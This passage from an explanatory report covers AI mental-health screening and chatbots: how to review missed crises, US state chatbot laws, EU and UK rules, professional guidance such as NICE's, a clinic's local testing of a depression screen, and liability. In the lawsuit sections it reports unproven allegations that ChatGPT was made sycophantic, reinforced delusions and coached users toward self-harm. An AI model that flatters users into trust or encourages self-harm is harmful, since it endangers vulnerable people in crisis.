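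The other 20 people scored even lower, so reviewing near misses won't find them. The service needs other sources, such as follow-up messages, complaints, hospital records and reports from clinicians. It should still review some random conversations, because they can show kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for.

Once the service knows about a missed crisis, it should decide whether to report it as a serious incident and then work out which part of the pathway failed:

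| What the review finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| Many similar users scored just below the threshold | The threshold |
| The user described a plan, but the score was very low | The model |
| The user was 15, and the maker had tested the tool only on adults | The label and the age checks, or the evidence if the maker wants to include teenagers |
| A clinician took the lack of an alert as proof that the user was safe | The label and the clinician's training |
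| The tool raised an alert, but nobody read it until the next day | The staffing or the handover |

One missed case is rarely a good reason to lower the threshold. At the original setting, the expected number of missed people is 50 a week, and a threshold low enough to catch one more of them could add hundreds of false alarms. A missed case is more useful for finding patterns in the cases the tool misses.

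Suppose a user writes that he has paid all his bills and given his dog away, and the tool scores him as low risk. Clinicians search past conversations and find 60 other people in crisis who hinted at suicide in similar ways, 40 of whom the tool missed. The maker retrains the model on half of the 60 conversations and tests it on the rest. It also reruns older test cases to check that the new version still recognises direct statements about suicide as well as the old one did, and estimates how many extra alerts reviewers would receive. In the United States, the maker may need a new clearance before release, unless its change control plan covers the update.

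If the new version still misses many of these hints, the label should warn clinicians that the tool often misses indirect signs of suicide risk, so that they ask patients about suicidal thoughts themselves.

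## What rules cover chatbots and apps that are not medical devices?

In the United States, chatbots and wellness apps that the FDA does not regulate as devices must still follow consumer-protection law, and a growing number of states have passed laws specifically for chatbots. Illinois and Nevada try to keep AI out of therapy. Utah, New York, California and most of the states that legislated in 2026 let chatbots discuss mental health but set conditions, such as telling users they are talking to a machine.

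| Law | Whom it covers | Main rule | Crisis protocol and public reporting | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 | Anyone who offers therapy to the public | Only licensed people may provide therapy | Neither | Up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |
| Nevada, AB 406 | AI providers, clinicians and public schools | No AI that offers or claims to offer professional mental-health care | Neither | Up to $15,000 per violation by AI providers | 1 July 2025 |
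| Utah, HB 452 | Suppliers of mental-health chatbots | Disclosure, privacy and advertising rules | Neither | Up to $2,500 per violation | 7 May 2025 |
| New York, Article 47 | Operators of AI companions | A reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a human | Protocol, but no reporting | Up to $15,000 a day | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclosure if users could mistake the chatbot for a human | Published protocol, and yearly reports from July 2027 | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2026 |
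| Washington, HB 2225 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclosure to all users, and limits on manipulative design | Protocol, published online | Suits under consumer-protection law | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclosure, and extra protection for minors | Protocol and yearly report, published online | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
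| New York, Article 48 | Providers of most conversational AI | Twelve types of feature banned for minors | Public website for complaints | Up to $25,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots that children use | Risk assessments, time limits and banned outputs | Stronger protocol, and published audit summaries | Up to $15,000 per affected child | Mostly 1 July 2027 |

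### Limits on AI therapy in Illinois and Nevada

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, so a company may not offer Illinois residents a chatbot that diagnoses depression. It is less clear whether the Act covers a tool that only suggests seeing a doctor.

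The act also limits how therapists use AI. They may use it for scheduling, record-keeping and similar support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". Taken literally, the last ban would stop an Illinois psychologist from using voice software that flags possible depression. The act makes no exception for software that FDA has authorised. Psychiatrists might not face the same restrictions, because the act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians.

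Nevada's law, *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), bars AI providers from stating or implying that their systems can provide professional mental-health care, and from calling a system a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care, including diagnosis, if a person did it.

Nevada's limits on clinicians include psychiatrists, who may use AI for administrative work, such as managing session notes, but not to provide care directly to a patient. The law seems to bar a psychiatrist from using an FDA-authorised AI autism aid, but not a paediatrician, who is not on its list of mental-health providers. A court might decide that federal device law overrides the ban, but the Nevada law itself makes no such exception. Public schools also may not use AI to do the mental-health work of a counsellor, psychologist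 or social worker.

Both states exempt self-help products that do not claim to offer therapy or professional care. Neither law requires these products to do anything when a user is suicidal.

### Utah's disclosure and privacy rules

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) allows mental-health chatbots but sets rules to protect their users. It covers generative AI that holds conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the supplier suggests, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. A company therefore cannot avoid the law just by leaving the word "therapy" out of its advertising.

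The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user starts, again if the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell users' health information or messages, and may share health information only in limited cases, such as with a contractor that helps run the chatbot. The supplier also may not use a person's messages to choose which products to advertise, so telling the chatbot about insomnia should not lead to an advertisement for sleeping pills.

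Utah exempts software that only analyses what people write in order to connect them with a human therapist. An intake tool such as Limbic Access might qualify, even though its questions are at least as sensitive as a therapy chatbot's.

The Utah chapter requires no crisis protocol. According to *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the bill does give suppliers a legal defence if they keep a detailed compliance policy. Utah therefore encourages companies to document their safeguards, while Illinois forbids the service.

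### Companion-chatbot laws

New York and California were responding to a different concern, that people form relationships with chatbots. New York's first law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. It applies only if a system remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go into a suicide prevention fund.

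The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) uses a broader definition, covering AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", whether or not the company designed it for that. An operator may not let a chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol.

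More states followed in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), an overview by a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that twelve states had enacted such laws by mid-year, although it names only eleven. All the laws it covers require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The laws in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, and those in Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

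*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes Washington's and Oregon's laws as a new generation of rules that also covers design and features that maximise engagement. Both states require companies to post on their websites their yearly accounts of how they handle suicidal users, according to *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

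Two other laws from 2026 more closely resemble Nevada's and Utah's. Tennessee has banned AI from presenting itself as a licensed mental-health professional since 1 July. Nebraska's Conversational AI Safety Act imposes safety and transparency duties from July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### What California's crisis reports will count

From 1 July 2027, operators of companion chatbots in California must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued and describe their protocols. The office must post data from these reports online. This will give the public its first regular figures from many companies at once, but the referral counts will be easy to misread.

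Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users in crisis during a year. The first refers 9,000 of them to a crisis line, along with 200,000 people who are not in crisis. The second refers 3,000 people in crisis and nobody else. The first company would report 209,000 referrals and the second 3,000, so the first chatbot would look far more dangerous even though it referred three times as many people in crisis.

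The law does not require operators to report the number of users, false alarms, missed crises or people who then reached help. It requires them to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but does not define them. If the office also published each chatbot's number of users and its results on a shared set of test conversations, readers could compare the companies more fairly.

### California's and New York's new rules for children

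California's second law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the final text. Before releasing or substantially changing a companion chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them. By default, children may use the chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day.

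The law affects screening because it requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated by FDA as a medical device. In most of US law, a company faces lighter rules if it disclaims a medical purpose, but here the disclaimer would disqualify it from the exception. No chatbot yet meets both conditions, so for now the rule works much like a ban.

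If an operator finds a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if that would not put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Displaying a phone number is not enough. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the text of the law gives them this choice. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot must tell a parent, if practicable, and keep the records for at least three years.

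Independent auditors must check larger companies' compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including most makers of specialised mental-health apps, are exempt until 2032. The auditors' full reports remain confidential, but companies must publish summaries. Children harmed by certain violations, or their parents, can sue.

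SB 1119 may leave a gap in protections for children in the first half of 2027. It deletes the older duties to remind children to take breaks and to stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for them. Because the deletion has no start date of its own, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but the new protections do not begin until 1 July. The crisis protocol for users of all ages stays in force throughout.

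New York's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers more products. It applies to generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in conversation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post that quotes the bill. Customer-service and research tools are exempt only if they cannot discuss other subjects. Providers may not offer minors, or anyone whose age they have not checked, features such as pretending to be human, building emotional dependency or encouraging self-harm. They must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that does not require government identification, as LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

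Besides the penalty in the table, a company could have to shut down its chatbot or destroy data, according to Levy's Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a public website will take complaints about possible violations.

### Would these laws reach a screening app?

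Most of these state laws would not cover the invented voice app that helps people "notice everyday dips in mood". It holds no conversation, so it is not a mental-health chatbot under Utah's law or a companion under New York's or California's. It could probably use the self-help exemptions in Illinois and Nevada if it didn't claim to offer therapy or diagnosis. An Illinois psychologist might break the law by using the app with a client, even though the client could download it at home.

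Now suppose the company adds a chatbot that remembers past answers and asks every evening how the user feels. If the company designed it to feel like a friend, New York would probably treat it as an AI companion and California as a companion chatbot. The company would then need a crisis protocol, but none of these laws would require it to check whether the software judged users' voices correctly.

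### Consumer-protection cases

The main state cases so far rely on older consumer-protection laws, which ban unfair or deceptive business practices. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, in January 2026. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes the case as reportedly the first by a state against a companion-chatbot company. Florida sued OpenAI in June.

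On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves. OpenAI responded that it has industry-leading protections for different ages and will keep adding safeguards. The cases are at an early stage and the claims are unproven.

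Consumer-protection law can apply to a product that no chatbot law mentions. If a company advertised without evidence that its wellness app was "95% accurate" at noticing depression, a state could sue over the claim without first settling whether the app was a medical device. But such cases usually come after people have used the product, and they leave other companies unsure how safe the product needed to be.

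The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar powers nationally. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. These topics could include mental-health harm but are much broader.

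### Can Washington override the states?

Congress could replace these state laws with a single national rule but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws.

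An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so companies must follow these laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Under the order, the proposal to Congress should also leave state child-safety laws in place. Adam's Law and New York's law for minors would therefore be less likely to be overridden than the Illinois and Nevada laws, which mainly restrict services for adults. States have continued to legislate despite the president's warnings, as Levy's report on the New York law shows.

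### The EU and the UK

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. The Act also bans the use of AI at work or in education to infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings such systems are legal, but they count as high-risk, and people must be told when they are being analysed. The duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

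These rules could apply to the voice app even if it is not a medical device, because "low mood" is arguably an emotion inferred from a person's voice. A chatbot that inferred low mood from typed messages would not be an emotion-recognition system under the Act, because text is not biometric data.

Britain has no general law on AI companions. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and services on which people see content from other users. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says this includes chatbots that let users share what they create or that search several websites. A private conversation with a chatbot that does neither can fall outside the Act. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide is already a crime in Britain, but these duties would not require a chatbot to recognise a depressed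 user who needs help.

### What companies know about users at risk

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and that its estimates could change.

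At rates this low, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the true share of users at risk were 0.06%, and the software that finds these conversations had 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It would correctly flag 0.054% of users and wrongly flag about 0.1%, or roughly 0.15% in total. The company would then report 1.2 million people at risk when the true number was 480,000. Errors could also make the estimate too low.

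Even the lower number would be very large. A company that has estimated how many suicidal people use its product cannot easily argue that it did not foresee such users. It may therefore worry that publishing the figures voluntarily would help people who sue it, which is a good reason for states to require them.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and several others brought by families. The settlement did not resolve whether the companies were legally responsible.

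Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nobody ended the conversations or alerted his family. In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. By October 2026, private plaintiffs had brought dozens of suits against the company, according to the report on the eight states' cases.

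If the Raine allegation is true, OpenAI's system detected risk many times, but the response that should have followed failed. If a court held OpenAI responsible on that basis, other companies whose tools detect risk would have a strong reason to build a working response to their alerts. The ruling could also lead some companies to stop looking for signs of suicide risk, unless the law required them to look, as New York's does for AI companions.

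### Should states ban AI therapy or set standards for it?

Supporters of a ban argue that therapy is skilled work with vulnerable people, and that states already forbid unlicensed humans to do it. In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the Illinois licensing department (IDFPR) presented the law as a way to protect patients from unregulated AI and to protect the jobs of qualified therapists. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, NASW Nevada, the state's association of social workers, welcomes the rule that "licensed professionals, not machines, deliver care". Therapists have a financial interest in these bans, though that does not make their argument wrong.

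Opponents of these bans worry about people who have no therapist. *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that Nevada could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. This assumes that a product has been shown to be safe and effective, but neither Nevada's law nor Illinois's lets a company win an exemption by proving that. Even a chatbot with excellent trial results and FDA authorisation would apparently remain banned.

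Business groups make a similar objection to New York's rules for minors. The state's Business Council said the rules would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, called the bill a huge victory for families. The objection is weaker here than in Nevada because New York bans particular features, which a company can remove.

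A company could also easily avoid a ban by renaming its "AI therapist" a "self-help companion" and deleting the word "treatment" from its website, while keeping the same model. Nevada's rule on systems "specifically programmed" to provide care applies whatever a product is called, but the state's self-help exemption depends on what the company claims about the product. Illinois's exemptions for peer support and religious counselling are harder to exploit because the act defines both as services that people provide.

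The bans may push users towards less suitable products. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that, after Illinois passed its law, Slingshot AI stopped offering its mental-health chatbot Ash there and urged would-be users to write to their legislators. People in Illinois could still talk about anxiety with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

Renaming has some value for users. A person who believes they have a therapist may stop looking for one, or may take a chatbot's reassurance as a professional opinion. Nevada's and Tennessee's bans on false titles address that problem with little reduction in access, and there is no good argument for letting software be presented as a psychiatrist.

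Safety standards allow products to stay available, but the current ones require little. Under New York's 2025 law, an operator must make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis service. The law does not set a minimum share of suicidal users that a chatbot must detect, or require a human to read alerts. A chatbot could comply while missing half the users in crisis and giving the rest a phone number. California's audits will go further for children, but auditors will mainly check whether a company has policies and follows them, rather than whether the policies are good.

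For screening, California's rule on diagnosing children is the most promising model, because it forbids unreviewed chatbots from diagnosing but allows FDA-regulated ones to do so. If the rule also covered adults, companies would gain much less from calling a diagnostic chatbot a wellness product, since the label would no longer let them escape scrutiny. Adults who now use ChatGPT for informal screening would also lose that option, at least until FDA authorises a replacement. A state could reduce that loss by letting any chatbot explain the symptoms of depression and suggest an assessment, as long as it did not tell users whether they had the condition.

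## What do professional bodies ask of clinicians and services?

Professional bodies ask clinicians to treat an AI result as one piece of evidence, check it, tell patients about it and take responsibility for the decision. They give services less help and seldom explain how a clinic can test whether a screening tool works on its own patients. The firmest advice comes from England, where NICE and the NHS tell clinicians not to use any tool to predict suicide. Most of this advice is not law, but a service that ignored it would have to explain why if a patient came to harm.

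### What the main bodies cover

The most detailed advice on consumer products is the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). The association wants independent auditors to check wellness and mental health AI models before release, and people to keep auditing a representative sample of conversations afterwards. It also asks clinicians to find out which chatbots and apps their patients use. In the association's survey of more than 1,200 US psychologists, over three-quarters said patients discussed AI in therapy, and the reported uses included finding a diagnosis (*Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*).

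However, the advisory excludes software that helps clinicians make decisions, so it does not help a psychologist choose a depression screen for a clinic.

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) has an app evaluation model with questions for clinicians about an app's background, privacy and safety, clinical foundation, usability and value for treatment. The model can help a clinician choose an app for one patient, but it doesn't replace a crisis plan or include a method for measuring missed cases, comparing groups or reporting incidents. In *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence*, the association urges particular caution about using AI to make decisions or entering patient data into it. That advisory is not the association's formal position on AI, according to Psychiatric News' *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice*. A separate position statement treats AI as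 an aid to clinicians.

The UK's Royal College of Psychiatrists (RCPsych) has concentrated on software that listens to appointments and drafts notes. In May 2026, it announced that it would publish guidance on this software with NHS England by September, and that the guidance would not cover other uses of AI (RCPsych, 2026). None of the five statements listed in its *Position Statements 2026* (2026) is about AI. The college does expect all psychiatrists to have basic digital skills, under its *Digital Literacy Framework*.

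The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists gives more practical advice in *Artificial intelligence and psychiatry*, which tells services to keep an inventory of their AI systems, prefer regulated tools and audit decisions made with AI support. In one of its fictional cases, a psychiatrist asks an AI tool how to answer a suicidal patient after hours and sends the tool's wording without reading it. The message does not involve emergency services, and the patient gets worse.

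The World Health Organization (WHO) addresses governments and developers more than individual clinics. In its guidance on large generative models, first published in 2024, it recommends that independent auditors examine widely used models after release and publish the results broken down by age, race and disability. This recommendation on group differences is stronger than those of the psychiatric colleges, but it is not specific to psychiatry.

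| | Intended use | Monitoring | Group differences | Incidents | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association | Wants rules to reflect how people actually use products | Audits before and after release | Bias tests and diverse research samples | No reporting route | Tested escalation pathways |
| RCPsych (planned guidance on note-taking) | Use cases and limits | Evaluation by the service | Needs of people with mental illness, learning disabilities or neurodivergence | Advice on raising concerns | Risk management in general |
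| RANZCP | Prefers regulated tools | Audits by the service | Controls for bias, but no error rates | Correct the record, but no reporting route | A clinician must take charge |
| WHO | Well-defined tasks | Independent audits after release | Published results by group | No route for clinics | General principles |

In March 2026, three Irish organisations representing 14,300 mental-health professionals called for a ban on AI therapy, according to IACP's *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI ‘therapy’* (2026).

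### Why NICE advises against predicting suicide

NICE's guideline *Self-harm* (2022) advises professionals not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment or discharged. NICE also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. Instead, it asks mental-health professionals to work out what makes each person more or less safe (a risk formulation) and plan care around that.

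In NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), the guideline committee gave three main reasons. It thought the tools predicted poorly. It feared services would withhold care from people with low scores, and members had seen some treatments go only to people labelled high risk. It also thought a label made risk seem fixed, so staff might miss new dangers.

The guideline is not mandatory, but NICE expects professionals to take it fully into account. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in 2025, extends the advice to all mental-health practitioners in England, including those in private practice. NHS England says that five people in contact with UK mental-health services die by suicide each day, and that staff had rated four of the five as low or no risk at their last contact. RCPsych (2025) supported the move away from "tick-box risk assessments".

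The four-in-five figure shows that a low rating is a bad reason to send someone home, but a tool that misses most deaths can still identify a group at much higher risk. If a service rates 95% of its patients as low risk and 80% of suicides occur among them, the other 5% of patients account for 20% of the suicides. Their risk is nearly five times that of the patients rated low risk.

The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asked training providers to promote the NICE advice, has a similar problem. It equated a positive predictive value below 5% with being wrong more than 95% of the time. That is true only for the people a tool flags. The tool is right about nearly all of the people it doesn't flag, who are the majority, because they survive.

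In direct comparisons, most risk scales predicted repeat self-harm no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse, according to a research summary in the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used*.

### Does the advice apply to machine learning?

NICE meant its advice to cover machine-learning tools, which its review question explicitly included, but it found no suitable evidence on them. It used two studies that didn't meet the review's criteria, because it had nothing better. One compared emergency staff with mental-health staff, and the other compared nurses with psychiatrists. The committee therefore relied mostly on its own experience. It discussed the lack of evidence on machine learning but did not recommend research, because it thought new findings were unlikely to change practice.

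In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) object to that reasoning. NICE looked for studies of what happens when services use a tool, which are rare throughout medicine, and so left out a large literature on how well tools predict. Nobody has shown that tools cause services to deny care more often than clinicians' unaided judgement does. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also criticise NHS England for extending the advice to other patients without a new evidence review. They still want researchers to test how models affect care before services adopt them.

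The evidence on prediction supports NICE's position more strongly than its own review did. Spittal and colleagues found that machine-learning models were no better than the older scales, and that there was too little evidence to change the guidelines. For people in hospital after self-harm, they recommend assessing everyone's needs, treating the risk factors that can change and providing proven aftercare. Two of Spittal's co-authors, Nav Kapur and Keith Hawton, have a stake in the dispute because NHS England based its guidance on their research. Fazel also has a stake, because he helped develop OxSATS.

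The committee's reasons apply to machine learning to different degrees. Most current models predict poorly. Any model that misses cases, even one much better than today's, could lead services to withhold care from people who need it. The objection to fixed labels is weaker, because software can recalculate a person's risk every night. But suicidal impulses can change within minutes, as NHS England notes, and a health record will not show these changes.

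It also matters whether a service uses a prediction to withhold care or to add it. The VA's programme in the United States contacts patients its model flags, and the others keep their usual care. Copying it in England would conflict with NHS England's guidance, even if no patient lost any care. The 2024 guideline from the US veterans and defence departments is more open to such programmes. According to Seyedsalehi and Fazel, it supports screening with validated tools and treats the effects of prediction models as unknown and a research priority.

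There is therefore a strong case against using AI to withhold care, and a much weaker one against using it to offer extra help. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry takes a similar position. Its *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* calls for rules and audits to ensure that automated systems do not withhold needed care or override clinical judgement.

NICE's advice does not apply to a depression screen that estimates only whether someone is depressed now. A crisis alert can also be compatible with the advice if it leads to a conversation. But it is dangerous for staff to treat the absence of an alert as a low-risk rating.

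### What a service must do before and after adopting a tool

The NHS in England treats two clinical safety standards for health software as mandatory. Under DCB0129, the maker identifies hazards and records how it has reduced them. Under DCB0160, the hospital or clinic does the same for its planned use of the software. Both the maker and the provider must name a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in this work. The provider can't rely on the maker's record alone, because a missed case is more dangerous where nobody else will assess the patient.

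NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems, and usability and accessibility. A product can meet these criteria even if no one has measured its accuracy among the buyer's own patients. POST's *AI and mental healthcare* (2025), a briefing for the UK Parliament, notes that several standards apply particularly to tools supplied to the NHS, so private clinics may face fewer checks.

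Recent NHS guidance has mostly covered note-taking software. It tells services to appoint a safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and assess the effect on data protection (HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025)). NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is for organisations, not for individual staff who want to use unauthorised apps. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* sets out eight principles for buying and using technology on psychiatric wards, but they do not cover community clinics.

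The NHS Confederation, which represents health organisations, cited a lack of guidance when it announced a user guide on AI in mental health (*New project to explore the role of AI in mental health services*). Limbic, which sells a screening chatbot, is a partner for the Confederation's related conference, so buyers should also seek independent advice.

In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It asks hospitals to:

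- set up governance for AI
- protect privacy and tell patients about AI
- secure their data
- keep checking quality after purchase
- report safety events confidentially
- assess risks and bias
- train staff

The guidance is voluntary, although the two organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a certification scheme. It covers what happens after a hospital starts using a tool more fully than the NHS purchasing criteria do, but it does not set an error rate at which the hospital should switch the tool off.

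### One clinic adopts a depression screen

Imagine a community mental-health clinic in England that wants software to score patients' written answers before their first appointment and show the clinician whether depression is likely. The software's maker reports a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%.

When a clinic buys a tool, its safety officer confirms that the tool is certified as a medical device and that its intended use covers the clinic's patients. She reads the maker's safety file and asks for error rates by age, sex, ethnicity and language. The contract requires the maker to notify the clinic of updates. The first hazard in the clinic's log is that a clinician may stop asking about mood because the software found nothing.

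**Local testing.** For three months, the software runs without showing anyone its results. Every new patient gets a full assessment anyway, so the test adds little work beyond a structured interview. Of 400 patients, 100 turn out to be depressed:

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 74 | 69 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 231 |

The sensitivity is 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 82%, so the software is probably doing worse than the maker reported. The clinic finds that the use of interpreters is a likely cause. The software missed 12 of the 20 depressed patients who had answered through an interpreter, but only 14 of the other 80, which gives a sensitivity of 83% for that second group. The clinic decides not to use the software with patients who need an interpreter.

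In training, staff practise on cases that the software got wrong. The main danger is automation bias. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist’s toolkit* (Roca, Zangri and colleagues, 2026) suggests presenting results as drafts that a clinician must actively confirm. The clinic goes further and hides the result until the clinician has recorded a first impression.

**Consent.** Before patients answer screening questions, the clinic should tell them that AI will score their answers, why, and who will see the result. Patients can refuse without waiting longer for an appointment. They can also ask for copies of their data, have errors corrected or object to its use. HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) lists these rights for note-taking software, and the same data-protection law covers screening tools.

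Clinicians can reject any of the software's results and record a reason. They should do so often, because only 52% of the patients it flagged in the test were depressed. If clinicians later diagnose depression in 95% of flagged patients, the clinic should suspect that they have stopped checking the results.

Staff record missed cases and software faults in the clinic's incident system. The safety officer looks for patterns, informs the maker, and reports an error through the Yellow Card scheme if it harmed someone or could have. The clinic repeats the test every year and after major updates. It decides in advance what result would make it stop using the software.

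The test also suggests the clinic may not need the software. One in ten unflagged patients was depressed, so the clinic can't safely shorten their assessments. If everyone still gets a full assessment, the software saves little time and mainly serves as a reminder to ask about depression.

### Who answers for a wrong result?

RANZCP tells psychiatrists that regulators and the organisations that defend doctors in legal disputes still hold them accountable for decisions informed by AI. Roca and colleagues, who present an AI assistant for psychologists, agree that responsibility stays with the clinician, but they ask what counts as reasonable reliance on an algorithm and how clinicians should document its role.

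RANZCP tells psychiatrists to verify AI output and record their own reasoning. Verification is straightforward when AI summarises notes that the psychiatrist can read, but much harder when a model combines hundreds of variables into one score. The clinician can still check that the patient belongs to the group the tool is for, that the answers entered are correct and that the result fits what the patient says. But a clinician who sees 20 patients a week cannot detect that an update has lowered the tool's sensitivity by ten percentage points.

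Responsibility should therefore depend on who could have prevented the error. Suppose the clinic's software finds no sign of depression in a man who is severely depressed, and nobody treats him:

| What went wrong | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The clinician ignored obvious symptoms because the software found nothing | The clinician |
| The clinic told staff to skip assessments for unflagged patients | The clinic |
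| The maker knew that an update had made the software worse and told nobody | The maker |
| The software made an expected error, and everyone followed sound procedures | Possibly nobody |

Courts may divide the blame differently. In England, they generally ask whether a clinician acted as a responsible body of colleagues would have, and an NHS employer usually pays for its staff's negligence. That test is hard to apply while the profession has no settled practice for using these tools. The man in the last case in the table might receive nothing. WHO has raised the idea of funds that compensate patients without proof of fault.

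The EU is about to make it easier to claim compensation from makers. Its Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and medically recognised psychological harm. A court can sometimes presume a defect if the product's complexity makes it too difficult to prove, but the patient would still need evidence that a defect was likely. A single missed case from a tool with a stated sensitivity of 85% may not be enough.

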